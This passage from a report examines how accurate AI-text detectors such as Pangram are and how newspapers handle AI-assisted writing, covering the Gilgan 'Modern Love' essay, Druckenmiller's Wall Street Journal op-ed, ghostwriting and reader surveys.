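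Results for one company's detector don't carry over to another's either. Epoch AI tested 495 human passages by 99 authors, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI, but Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages. A detector that wrongly flags fiction might also wrongly flag a personal essay that reads like a story.

The closest test to Gilgan's case uses university admissions essays, in which applicants write about their own lives and plans. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied nearly 7,500 applications to a master's program in public policy, each with at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. They checked the older essays with Pangram 3.1, which came out two months before Tuch's post. In each of the three years from 2020 to 2022, Pangram labelled no more than 0.1 percent of the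 essays "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels, the share rose to 1.4 percent in 2020, 1.6 percent in 2021 and 2.8 percent in 2022. (The 2022 deadline was the day after ChatGPT's release, so a few of that year's flags could be correct.)

Gilgan's score was below the level at which Pangram labels a whole text "AI", so the relevant label for her essay is "mixed". The false positive rate that applies to it is therefore nearer 1 or 3 percent than the 0.01 percent that Visokay and colleagues found for web pages.

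The gap may exist because Pangram 4 is better than 3.1, because personal essays are harder to classify than web pages, or because the admissions essays were private. A detector may do better on public texts that it was trained to label as human than on new ones, and Jabarian and Imas used public material, as did Visokay and colleagues. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, avoided this problem by testing two science fiction novels that he wrote years before ChatGPT and never published. Pangram flagged none of their roughly 70,000 words, nor any of some 10,000 words from his newer unpublished blog posts. But another writer's style might give different results.

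### How much AI text it misses

For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the web pages that chatbots cite, Allaham and Diakopoulos first tried two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts from a standard collection. Neither made a mistake. They then tested 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had accused of publishing AI slop. After the researchers sorted the "mixed" results as either human or AI, Pangram classed 33 articles as human, a miss rate of 31.4 percent if all the articles were AI-generated.

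The researchers couldn't confirm that AI wrote all the articles, and a website that publishes plenty of AI text may also publish some human writing. GPTZero classed 32 articles as human, and the researchers' figures imply that 23 of these were among the 33 that Pangram classed as human. If people wrote those 23 and AI wrote the other 82, Pangram missed 10 of 82, or about 12 percent. That is much lower than 31 percent, but still far worse than its perfect result on the standard collection.

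Epoch AI also found that the miss rate depends on the text. Pangram caught all 297 passages that language models wrote from a short, plain instruction. In a harder test, it missed 30 of 297, or 10 percent. It missed a quarter of the scientific passages, but 4 percent of the blog posts and 1 percent of the fiction.

Detectors can also miss text from new language models until they are updated. Pangram (2026) told customers in May that it had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and that version 3.3 was meant to reduce this. Kharisma (2026) reports in *Pangram 4 review* that, by the company's own count, version 4 cut the miss rate on one set of texts from 1.99 to 0.34 percent.

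Detector makers try hardest to avoid false positives, so a "human" verdict is usually weaker evidence than an "AI" verdict. This is one reason to give little weight to the detector that found no AI in Gilgan's essay.

### The passage and the essay around it

In July 2026 someone accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in a post from about a year earlier, pointing to a section on the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram labelled the section, about 300 words long, 100 percent AI with high confidence. It labelled the whole essay of about 5,000 words 100 percent human, also with high confidence. When he split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled some of those 100 percent human too.

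deBoer says that no language model writes or edits anything he publishes. If so, Pangram was right about the essay and wrong about the section. But even a reader who doesn't believe him can see that the two verdicts can't both be right.

The program's design probably explains the contradiction. According to Emi and colleagues, version 3.1 removes outliers when it combines the scores of neighbouring windows. The section made up about 6 percent of deBoer's essay. If it scored high and everything around it scored low, the program may have discarded the high score as an outlier. deBoer used a later version, so this explanation isn't certain.

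A detector can reasonably consider the surrounding text, because if 94 percent of an essay looks human, that is some evidence that the same person wrote the rest. But Pangram's verdict on a passage can then depend on how much of the essay someone pastes in. An accuser who tests only the most suspicious section removes the context that might have cleared the writer.

Picking out a section also gives the detector more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of human passages, and its errors are independent, then the chance of at least one false flag in *n* passages is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This formula fits the admissions essays fairly closely. In 2020 Pangram flagged 1.4 percent of the essays as "AI" or "mixed", so by the formula, an applicant with five essays had a 6.8 percent chance of at least one flag. Isley and colleagues found that 6.3 percent of applicants had one.

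A 5,000-word essay contains about sixteen 300-word passages. If Pangram wrongly flags 1.4 percent of human passages, an entirely human essay of that length would have roughly a one in five chance of containing a passage that gets flagged when tested separately. deBoer's passage got the much rarer "AI" label. If 0.1 percent of human passages get that label, the chance per essay would be about 1.6 percent, but searching 1,000 human essays this way would still wrongly flag work by about 16 writers. Tuhin Chakrabarty ran Gilgan's whole column through Pangram, so this objection to testing passages separately doesn't apply to her score.

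Short passages are hard to classify because a detector combines many weak clues, such as word choice and sentence structure, and a short text contains fewer of them. One odd phrase then has more influence on the result. Whitcomb cites Pangram's report on version 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.02 percent for texts of 50 to 99 words and a miss rate of around 1.5 percent. Both rates are low, but Pangram measured them on its own test set. Kharisma notes that version 4 is not intended for texts under 50 words. Tuch's screenshot, at 65 words, is slightly above that minimum.

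deBoer also complained that many people mistake the percentage for Pangram's confidence, which the program reports separately. He found it suspicious that so many results were exactly 0 or 100, given that much published AI writing is probably mixed with the writer's own words.

### The dispute over African writers

In August, Timi Olagunju argued in the Pan-African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* (2026) that polished writing was putting innocent people under suspicion. In Whitcomb's summary of the argument, detectors are biased against African writers because teachers and others have encouraged these writers to use careful, grammatically correct English. Language models learned their fluency from people, and Olagunju thinks writers shouldn't have to make mistakes to prove they are human.

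Whitcomb reports that a blogger called Cremieux answered by testing older articles. If careful African English triggers Pangram, the detector should also flag articles from before many people wrote with chatbots. Cremieux ran 150 articles that the Review had published before 2024 through Pangram, which flagged none. The share of flagged articles rose in 2024 and climbed steeply in 2025 and 2026. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told Cremieux that the company had not trained its detector on the Review's articles.

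This is a good answer to the claim that the Review's usual style sets off the detector. It can't rule out a small bias, since a detector that wrongly flagged 2 percent of such articles would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of 150. One magazine's contributors also don't represent all African writers. The admissions study adds some evidence against bias. Isley and colleagues mainly used GPTZero and found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others.

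Whitcomb also mocks Olagunju because Pangram labelled his article 100 percent AI. That label has no bearing on whether his argument is right, and citing it assumes that the detector can be trusted, which Olagunju disputes. The older articles are much better evidence.

In the Pan-African Review, Olagunju also asks for clear rules, transparent evidence, human review and a chance to respond before an accusation damages someone's reputation, safeguards that would matter even if detectors were unbiased. In October the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after making the award, because a journalist had reported that a detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, knew of no conclusive finding when they wrote. Even a detector with a tiny error rate will eventually be wrong about someone, and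 that person needs a way to answer. Pangram acknowledges in its documentation for version 3.3 that its error rate isn't zero and that false accusations can cause reputational damage and emotional trauma.

### Mixed and AI-edited text

Spero told CJR that "we're detecting whether something is an android or a human". The comparison suits an essay written entirely by a person or entirely by a chatbot, but it is less helpful for one that a person wrote with a chatbot's help, like Gilgan's.

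If a chatbot writes whole paragraphs of an essay, a detector can look for where they begin and end, though it may misplace the boundaries of short ones. When a chatbot edits a person's writing, there are no such boundaries to find. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that replaces every word of a person's paragraph with a synonym. Each sentence then expresses the person's ideas in the chatbot's words, so none belongs entirely to either.

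EditLens is the method behind version 3 of Pangram, which scores how heavily AI has edited a text. The researchers define the amount of change between a human text *x* and its edited version *y* as Δ(*x*, *y*) = 1 − sim(*x*, *y*). They tried two measures of similarity. One converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the lists. The other counts how many phrases in the edited version have a close match in the original, so Δ is zero if the AI only deletes sentences.

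To check these measures, three people with long experience with AI text compared pairs of edited versions and chose the one with more AI editing. Their choices agreed fairly well with the automatic measures, at about 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

In use, the detector has only the edited text. The best possible prediction of Δ is then

*f*\*(*y*) = E[Δ(*X*, *y*) | *Y* = *y*],

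which is the average amount of change over all the originals that could have led to this text, with likelier originals counting for more. Applied to Gilgan's essay, the program would be estimating its distance from a draft that it has never seen. Suppose that one possible draft was almost identical to the published essay and another was very different. The program would have to give the same score in both cases, since the published words are the same.

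Even so, EditLens is a clear improvement on the older Pangram. Thai and colleagues report that it was right 94.0 percent of the time when separating human text from text that AI had written or edited, compared with 80.7 percent for the older program. The older program gave nearly every edited text a score close to 0 or 1, while EditLens's scores rose as the editing got heavier.

But a detector that is good at noticing AI editing will flag people who used AI only to polish their writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts of research papers from 2013 to 2015, and Pangram flagged none of the originals. After a language model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the rates after light editing were 80 and 49 percent, though some of those originals may already have contained AI text.

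These flags are correct under a rule that forbids all AI editing, such as the Times's freelancer policy, though most of them are false accusations under a rule that allows polishing but forbids AI-generated passages.

The overall percentage doesn't separate polishing from AI-generated passages either. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) calculates a book's score from Pangram's output by counting the windows of text with any label other than "Human Written":

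*P* = 100 × (windows not labelled "Human Written") / (all windows).

A window lightly edited by AI counts as much as one that a chatbot wrote from scratch. An essay with such editing in every window would score 100, while one with AI-generated text in three-fifths of its windows and no AI use in the rest would score 60.

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, November 2026) argues that such percentages are outputs of the tool, not measured shares of machine text. In several trials with Pangram, Las Vergnas found, much as deBoer had, that identical sentences could change category when the surrounding text changed. He also submitted a 2024 journal article that openly included ChatGPT text, and Pangram rated it 93 percent human.

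That last trial is weaker evidence than it seems, because the file was a PDF that also contained human writing and references. According to Las Vergnas, the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes reference sections and AI translations from intended use and warns of problems with text extracted from PDFs. Kharisma reports that version 4 also excludes computer code, tables of contents, technical manuals and writing from templates. Las Vergnas says that his trials don't measure an error rate. None of these exclusions covers a 1,500-word personal essay in English, so they can't excuse a mistake about Gilgan's.

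In his better argument, which doesn't depend on a trial, he imagines two researchers who each ask a chatbot to put an argument into words and receive identical text. One let the chatbot construct the argument and accepted it without thinking, while the other worked it out and tested it over a long exchange. No detector, however accurate, could tell the two apart, because the difference isn't in the text.

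Las Vergnas wrote his paper in a similar way to how Gilgan says she wrote her essay. He discussed it at length with a chatbot, rewrote the final version himself, had the chatbot correct the syntax and adopted four of its suggestions. Pangram's score rose from 10 percent AI to 23 percent, then fell to 17 percent after the last corrections. Heavy use of a chatbot can therefore result in a much lower score than Gilgan's, but this is only one paper, written in French and tested on a later version of Pangram.

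### What a flag is worth

The chance that a flag is right depends on the detector's error rates and on how common AI text is among the essays tested. If π is the share of essays that contain AI text, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate, then the share of flags that are right is *s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π)).

Suppose that 3 percent of essays contain AI text and the detector catches 80 percent of them. Among 10,000 essays, 300 contain AI text, and the detector flags 240 of these. The other 9,700 are human-written, and the number of false flags depends on the false-positive rate, *f*. The table includes 1.4 and 2.8 percent, the lowest and highest rates that Isley and colleagues found when they counted "mixed" labels.

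| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 240 | 10 | 96% |
| 1.4% | 240 | 136 | 64% |
| 2.8% | 240 | 272 | 47% |
| 5% | 240 | 485 | 33% |

If the detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of human essays, two out of three flagged writers would be innocent. At 2.8 percent, about half would be. An editor who scanned every submission and rejected those labeled "mixed" could therefore be very unfair to contributors. Acting only on the "AI" label would lead to far fewer mistakes.

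The 3 percent and 80 percent are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the 3 percent. It also applies only to essays picked at random, whereas Chakrabarty tested Gilgan's column because Tuch had already said it read like AI text. If half of the essays that attract such suspicion contain AI text, about 97 percent of flags would be right at a false positive rate of 2.8 percent, and 94 percent at a rate of 5 percent. Nobody knows the true share, but it should be well above 3 percent, since some readers can recognise AI text much better than chance.

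For Gilgan, the calculation answers a question that is no longer open, since she has said that she used chatbots.

### The five results again

The five results for Gilgan's essay ranged from no AI to more than 60 percent. That range is less surprising given the tests Visokay and colleagues ran on 258 essays and scientific texts that people wrote with language models, with records of how much each model contributed. The open-source Pangram model flagged 94.2 percent of these texts, while Binoculars, which measures how predictable the wording is, flagged only 34.1 percent. Two detectors can therefore easily disagree about an AI-assisted essay, and the result of no AI doesn't show that Pangram was wrong.

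The agreement between the four detectors that suspected AI may also be stronger evidence than it first seemed, even though they all analysed the same printed text. Visokay and colleagues compared the same two programs on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both programs flagged the same 5,278 pages, slightly fewer than the 5,422 expected by chance. When one of these two programs, which work very differently, wrongly flagged a page, the other was no more likely to flag it too. The Atlantic's unnamed detectors may be more alike, in which case their agreement would mean less.

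Daniel Jones's editing is now a less likely explanation for the high score. The program in *MixDetect*, whose overall scores closely follow those of EditLens, gave nearly the same score before and after ordinary human editing, and it scored AI text lower once a person had edited it. If Pangram behaves the same way, Jones's changes would have left Gilgan's score unchanged or lowered it. But some other detectors react to professional editing, so his work may still have affected the other results.

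New evidence also bears on whether Gilgan could have taken only ideas and advice from the chatbots. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that Pangram 4.1 correctly classified 96.0 percent of texts that people had written from AI ideas, compared with 99.9 percent of entirely human texts. A writer who took only ideas would therefore be unlikely to get a high AI score, but one who accepted light AI editing could easily get one, judging by the study of research abstracts. The two studies used different kinds of text, so they don't give exact odds for a personal essay. But together they make it more likely that chatbots reworded some of Gilgan's sentences, as her remark about editors who rephrase things already suggested.

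The results can't show how many sentences AI wrote. A score of a little over 60 percent could come from light editing in most of the essay or from AI-generated passages in more than half of it. It would be worth running the essay through Pangram 4.1, which might give a different number, but the new score would have the same limitation. No detector could test Gilgan's claim that she pasted nothing, because a sentence looks the same whether it was pasted or typed.

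## August 2026: The Wall Street Journal defends an AI-written op-ed

On Monday 24 August 2026, The Wall Street Journal published an op-ed by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller. The AI detector Pangram scored it 100 percent AI. The next day Druckenmiller told a reporter that "of course" he had used AI. The Journal defended him and left the piece up without adding a note. Because he had admitted using AI, the detector's accuracy was almost irrelevant, and people argued about whether his use of it mattered.

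### Druckenmiller's op-ed

Druckenmiller founded the hedge fund Duquesne Capital and once worked with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent under George Soros. Bessent's Treasury had been buying back more of its own long-term bonds, which tends to raise their price and lower their yield, the interest rate the government must offer. 龙 summarised the op-ed for Chinese readers in *贝森特的老师”强烈反对贝森特*. Druckenmiller saw no case for holding yields down with inflation at 3 to 4 percent, unemployment at 4.1 percent and a deficit near 6 percent of GDP. He argued that high yields are the last remaining pressure on politicians to control the debt, so suppressing them encourages politicians to delay. He also recalled that the Federal Reserve capped long-term yields from 1942 to 1951, and that double-digit inflation followed.

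Readers soon noticed sentences such as "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management," which follows the same pattern as Gilgan's "I didn't give up. I shifted." Druckenmiller's contrast has a purpose, since his main complaint was that the Treasury had turned a tool for keeping bonds easy to trade into one for controlling their price. The economist Claudia Sahm posted the Pangram result on social media.

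NOTUS reported his admission in *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He said that he now writes everything with AI, for the same reason that he uses a calculator for math. But he denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. He presumably accepted others, so his own account implies that AI generated some of the wording. His account is compatible with a score of 100 percent, because a chatbot could have phrased every passage of an argument that he supplied and corrected.

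Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop* criticized the calculator analogy. A calculator does one narrow task and can't build a financial model or choose its assumptions. The analogy therefore works only if Druckenmiller did the thinking and left the phrasing to the chatbot, as he says he did.

### Gigot's argument

Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's editorial page, issued a statement on the Tuesday and then wrote a column. *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) reprints long extracts from the column, and To Vima paraphrases the rest.

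Gigot judges a contributor's piece by whether it makes the author's own argument and whether the author has "the standing and credibility to make it". Druckenmiller meets both criteria. He has decades of experience in the markets, the paper has known him for years, and nobody doubts that he believes what the op-ed says. Gigot suspects Druckenmiller's staff helped with his earlier pieces for the Journal. This time AI helped, "but in each case the ideas were his".

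He also points out that politicians and chief executives often employ speechwriters or hire a Washington writing firm. "How different is that from using AI to streamline an essay?" he asks. He objects to treating AI use as a yes-or-no question, because people use it in different ways. The Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle, for example, has said she uses AI as a sounding board.

Gigot is much stricter with his own staff, who may not use AI to draft columns or editorials. He says readers need to know that the Journal's writers aren't getting their ideas or prose from a machine, and that young writers who don't learn to write for themselves "should leave the business". He adds that half the fun of reading the columnist Holman Jenkins is his idiosyncratic style.

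The New York Times does the reverse. It has let its staff tighten paragraphs with approved AI tools but forbids freelancers any such help. The Times seems to see outside contributors as writers it can't supervise, while Gigot sees them as experts who aren't writers. Either view may be right, depending on the contributor.

Gigot doubts that disclosure would work in practice, since editors might have to question every contributor about exactly how they used a chatbot. He concedes that the episode may tempt people to send in low-effort AI work, which his team will try to reject, as it always has. He thinks Druckenmiller was criticised mainly for admitting that he had used AI.

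The practical objection to disclosure doesn't explain what the Journal did here, though it is reasonable for the hundreds of contributors whose methods an editor doesn't know. By Tuesday the editors knew that Druckenmiller had used AI, because he had told a reporter. They could have added a sentence saying so without questioning anybody, but *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that they added nothing.

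### Whether the ideas were enough

Wall Street's reaction partly supports Gigot. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* reported that the finance world paid more attention to the op-ed's substance than to its style. Sahm called the use of AI "the sickest burn of 2026" because Druckenmiller hadn't even wasted his time writing up why Bessent was wrong. Bessent answered the criticism on its merits. In International Business Times' *Bessent Addresses His Mentor's Criticism Of U.S. Debt Buybacks* (2026), he called Druckenmiller a great investor and pointed out that American bonds had outperformed other markets since the president took office.

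Outside finance, the use of AI soon overshadowed the op-ed's argument. *The Druckenmiller op-ed proves AI detection was never the point* (Pachal, 2026) argues that detectors can't prevent this, because readers judge AI writing on sight and the author loses credibility with them. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Nover that writing an entire piece with AI breaks current norms and that the Journal should at least have disclosed it. He also thought the op-ed was badly written and said "it ain't working" if AI was supposed to help Druckenmiller express himself.

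Chris Roberts, who teaches journalism ethics at the University of Alabama, told NOTUS that using AI raises the question of how much time and thought went into a piece. The investor Jason Calacanis was harsher, writing that an opinion isn't worth publishing if its author can't be bothered to write it. But effort is a poor measure of an op-ed's value. Druckenmiller has been thinking about bond markets for most of his life, and a few more hours of writing would have added little to his thinking.

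A more serious problem is that an argument can be the author's own while the evidence for it comes from somewhere else. The op-ed claims, roughly, that a credible plan to repair the budget would do more for long-term yields than a buyback programme a thousand times as large. Readers who trust Druckenmiller will take this as an experienced investor's estimate, even if a chatbot added the number for effect. Nobody has shown that this happened, and he may well have come up with the figure himself. But Gigot's test wouldn't catch a number added by a chatbot, because the overall argument would still be Druckenmiller's.

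The test also relies on authors knowing which ideas are theirs. In *Feels like thinking*, Requarth (2026) argues that writers who use AI will insist that their ideas are their own but may be unable to tell. The Journal could partly check this for Druckenmiller by comparing the op-ed with what he has said over the years, since it has published him before, but it couldn't do the same for a writer it didn't know.

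Gigot's test therefore works best for famous people. Dhawan (2026) complains in *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire* that the same conduct can end anyone else's career, and the word "standing" makes the double standard almost explicit. But the publication's rules seem to matter at least as much as the author's wealth. Earlier in August, the Financial Times published a column on tariffs by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, then disclosed in a note that he had used AI to condense a longer draft, which its code of conduct prohibits. Hausmann also has standing, and condensing his own draft would easily pass Gigot's test, so an editor at the Journal would probably have defended him.

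LoGiurato (2026), in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon*, reports that the Journal's newsroom staff and union also raised concerns about the precedent. The newsroom and the opinion section have separate standards, but readers may not know that when they see both under the Journal's name.

### Speechwriters and chatbots

Gigot's critics found his comparison with ghostwriting the hardest part of his argument to dismiss. Joe Weisenthal, who co-hosts a Bloomberg podcast, wrote that prominent people had long published op-eds "entirely written by some underling" without much controversy. He thinks the only lasting question will be whether the writing is good. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) agreed that replacing a public relations firm with AI often just replaces one kind of slop with another, but still called for the Journal to disclose the use of AI.

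In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, the media critic Kennedy (2026) describes two ways of treating ghostwriters and AI alike. He quotes Richard Tofel, who thinks there is less need to disclose either because readers roughly understand how a chief executive's op-ed gets written. Tofel would make editors responsible for finding out who or what wrote a piece and for ensuring that the person who signs it stands behind every word. Kennedy would rather disclose both. He expects disclosure to weaken the author's argument with readers, and thinks it should.

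Either rule is more consistent than silently accepting ghostwriters while treating AI as a scandal. Tofel's rule requires more of editors than it seems to, because "every word" includes the statistics, and an editor who asks who wrote a piece is already asking most of the questions Gigot wants to avoid.

A ghostwriter still differs from a chatbot in being a person who can refuse to write something and can later explain where a claim came from. Each ghostwriter also works for a limited number of clients. Michael Socolow, a media historian at the University of Maine, said the Journal was devaluing its opinion section by making it "fungible", meaning one piece could replace another. That is a reasonable worry if many contributors use the same few chatbots, although op-eds from politicians' press offices were hardly distinctive before chatbots.

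Kennedy also recalls Joe Biden's campaign for the 1988 presidential nomination. Nobody minded that Biden spoke words his speechwriters had written, but he had to leave the race after using words from the British politician Neil Kinnock. People accept words written for the speaker but condemn words taken from someone else. A writer who uses a chatbot may not know whether its words were taken from someone else. Alex Preston thought he was getting help with his book review, but some of the text he got came from The Guardian.

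### What other opinion editors said

The Atlantic headlined Will Oremus's article on the affair "A Turning Point in AI Writing", according to NextDraft's *By and Byline*. Oremus describes Gigot as mocking the "media pharisees" who criticise automated writing. If the Journal's defence was a turning point, other opinion sections might follow.

Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers about AI-written op-eds, and none of those who answered would accept them, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*. The Media Copilot, which published this summary, discloses that it drafted it with AI. The Los Angeles Times lets contributors use AI for research but doesn't accept generated text. USA Today allows AI only for basic spelling and grammar checks. Chris Jones of the Chicago Tribune wants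 "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans. Period."

These answers show what editors will defend in public, which may differ from what they print. An editor who quietly accepts AI text had good reason not to reply to Benton. Megan Schrader of The Denver Post screens submissions with Grammarly's detector but is certain that her paper has unknowingly published AI text. According to Semafor's August analysis, The Washington Post has guest writers confirm that they created their work without AI or even "editing software", yet Pangram flagged 17 of its guest pieces in one month. New York Focus ran 43 recent op-eds by New York politicians through Pangram, which flagged more than half as containing some AI text.

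Helen Jung of The Oregonian thinks it would be hard to justify forbidding ordinary contributors to polish their own writing with AI, because newspapers already publish op-eds that communications staff write for executives and officials. But she wouldn't let AI produce the argument or the draft. Her rule would allow much of what Gilgan describes, and would probably exclude an op-ed like Druckenmiller's if AI wrote the first draft. Executives could still have people draft for them, so the rule wouldn't fully remove the unfairness she mentions.

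### An earlier case at Fortune

Other editors had accepted AI writing before Gigot did. Newsweek has let its writers use AI since 2023, according to AllSides. On 26 March 2026, four days after Becky Tuch's post about Gilgan, the Journal's newsroom profiled Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at the business magazine Fortune who had produced more than 600 stories with AI help.

Lichtenberg described his methods to Simon and Adami in *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*. He may start from a press release, a bank's research note or a survey and have AI gather and synthesise the material. For longer features, AI has helped with transcripts and outlines. He then checks the numbers and quotations against the originals, and says he makes the final judgement on every word. His boss told the Journal that most of the stories are at least half Lichtenberg's own work.

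He had the full approval of his employer, Fortune, which had given him an AI pilot to run and plenty of freedom to experiment. Other journalists were much less accepting. He told Simon and Adami about angry messages calling him a robot and arguments with close friends. He compared AI to the synthesiser, which sounded off-putting in rock music in 1971 but like a classic instrument ten years later.

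Lichtenberg and Druckenmiller defend almost opposite ways of dividing the work with AI. Lichtenberg has AI collect the material and says the voice and interpretation should be his. Druckenmiller says the message is his and doesn't much care about the voice. Gilgan says both the material and the voice are hers, so her account is the most demanding of the three, and AI wording would undermine it most.

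### The cases compared

| | Gilgan | Druckenmiller | Hausmann | Lichtenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What readers come for | A person's account of her own life | A financier's judgement | An economist's analysis | Fast business news |
| Whether the author admitted using AI | Yes, when a journalist asked, but she denies pasting in wording | Yes, when a journalist asked | The newspaper's note reports it | Yes, in interviews |
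| Whether the rules allowed it | Unclear | Yes, according to the Journal | No | Yes |
| How readers found out | The Atlantic's report | NOTUS's report | A note on the column | Press coverage |

Gilgan and Druckenmiller both admitted using AI only after people accused them, and in both cases readers learned about it from another publication. Gilgan admitted to less than Druckenmiller, but critics treated her account with more suspicion.

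The papers' rules explain some of the difference. Gigot could say that Druckenmiller had broken no rules, while the Times's general statement about Gilgan's essay didn't make clear whether its rules allowed what she had done. But critics such as Livingstone would have objected even if the rules had clearly allowed it, because they thought a personal essay should come out of the writer's own struggle with the material. Their objection depends on what readers expect from a memoir.

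### Whether Gigot's argument covers a personal essay

Gilgan would pass his test if it were applied literally. Nobody has better standing than she does to describe losing custody of her son, and the story is hers however much AI helped with the wording.

Gigot's reasons for excusing Druckenmiller apply much less well to Gilgan. He says outside contributors "aren't professional writers" and offer expertise and public standing instead. Gilgan has been publishing since 2017, hoped the essay would help her sell a novel, and had no public standing that would interest the Times. "Modern Love" rejects nearly all its submissions, and many of the rejected writers must also have been through something terrible, so an essay is accepted partly because of how the author tells it. Gigot's reasons for being strict with his staff fit Gilgan much better. If readers of Holman Jenkins are entitled to his own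 prose because they enjoy it, readers of a personal essay are entitled to its author's own prose for the same reason.

A memoir's content is also harder to separate from its wording than an op-ed's. Somebody could rewrite Druckenmiller's line about high yields, "that isn't a crisis. It is an invoice", without changing his view of the bond market. But when Gilgan describes her twelve-year-old son's feelings as "the flat finality" of an exhausted heart, she is making a claim about what he felt, as she understood it. If a chatbot had suggested that phrase, which nobody has established, part of her testimony would have come from a program with no firsthand knowledge of the boy.

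She could reply that a writer can recognise a phrase as true without having invented it, as people do when a line in a poem describes their own grief. That is fair, and a suggested phrase would be much less troubling if she had considered it carefully. But people can misjudge this. The participants who edited AI drafts for Baumler and colleagues seem to have overestimated how much the results sounded like them.

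So Gigot's argument applies to the facts of a personal essay and perhaps its structure, but not to much of its language. It would justify a chatbot telling Gilgan that her story needed a tighter arc, but it gives little support for a chatbot writing the passage about her son.

### Ghostwritten memoirs

People who object to AI in memoirs have to explain why they accept ghostwritten ones. Millions bought Prince Harry's *Spare*, even though the press had reported long before publication that the novelist and journalist J. R. Moehringer was writing it.

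The objection about deception applies equally to AI help and ghostwriting. Unlike readers of a celebrity's memoir, who generally assume that somebody helped, readers of "Modern Love" assume that the named author wrote the essay. If Gilgan had secretly paid a ghostwriter, they would have had as much reason to feel misled, and perhaps more, since she says she wrote the actual essay herself.

Livingstone's concern about what the writer loses also applies partly to ghostwriting. Someone who hires a ghostwriter skips the months of revision in which she might have found that her first version of the story was too simple. But a good ghostwriter spends much of that time asking awkward questions, and can notice when an answer doesn't fit an earlier one. A chatbot can also ask questions if the writer wants it to, but in the relay experiment by Li and colleagues, AI contributors mostly rephrased the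 story they received.

A ghostwriter and a language model differ most in how they handle missing details. A ghostwriter who doesn't know what was on the kitchen table can ask, and knows that making it up would be dishonest. A language model asked to make the scene more vivid may invent something. The author can catch this if she remembers the room, but memories of thirteen years ago are often vague, and a plausible detail could replace what she remembers. Because the column requires essays to be entirely true, this is a stronger objection to AI than to a ghostwriter. It applies to a chatbot that writes or embellishes scenes, and much less to one that only comments on a draft.

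## What readers want to be told, and what disclosure does

The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal made opposite rules for outside contributors, and both rules depend partly on guesses about readers. Gigot assumes that people who read an op-ed mainly want to know whose argument it is. The Times's ban makes more sense if readers expect the sentences to be a person's own. Surveys and experiments offer some evidence on both guesses. They also show that people want to know when AI made something but tend to think less of a writer who tells them.

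### What people tell pollsters

In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how important it is "to be able to tell" whether AI or people made pictures, videos and text (Pew Research Center, 2025). Futurism reported that 76 percent called it extremely or very important, and that 53 percent had little or no confidence in their own ability to tell. Their doubt is justified, since most readers in the tests described earlier did little better than guessing. Most people will therefore know that a text is AI-generated only if somebody tells them.

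The 76 percent is weaker support for labels on newspaper essays than it looks. Someone who worries about faked videos but has never thought about essays would also answer "extremely important". Pew also offered only two possible makers, AI and people, so respondents could not say whether they would want to know that a person had written an essay with AI help, as Gilgan says she did.

Pew also asked people how they would react if they found out afterwards that AI had been involved. It gave them seven scenarios, such as learning that AI had made a painting they really liked. In all seven, more people expected to react negatively than positively, but many said their view wouldn't change. Readers of Gilgan's essay were in a similar position, because they learned about the chatbots four months after the Times published it.

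Surveys by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, come closer to separating AI writing from lesser kinds of help. Its 2024 Digital News Report surveyed nearly 100,000 people in 47 countries. According to IBC, 52 percent of Americans and 63 percent of Britons said they would be uncomfortable with news produced mostly with AI. People were more comfortable with AI for background tasks such as transcription and translation. In 2025 the institute asked people in six countries about AI and news. *What the public wants*, a summary for newsrooms, reports that trust in AI-generated journalism was still low, although more people were using AI to get news.

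For the 2026 edition, the Reuters Institute surveyed 97,520 people in 48 countries and territories. It concentrated on chatbots as a source of news and found that 20 percent of people trust chatbots' answers, while 37 percent trust the news in general. In Britain only 6 percent trust chatbots. These figures give a newspaper a commercial reason to protect its reputation for human work. They don't show whether the discomfort of 2024 has eased, because asking a chatbot for the news is different from reading a newspaper that has printed AI text.

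None of these questions covers what Gilgan describes. Commenting on a memoir or rephrasing its sentences is very different from transcribing an interview, and people may judge a personal essay differently from a news report. Pew Research Center found that Americans are more open to AI in weather forecasting than in personal matters such as religion and matchmaking. If the same is true of reading, an essay about losing a child is among the pieces in a newspaper where readers would be least likely to accept AI help.

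### The same text under two labels

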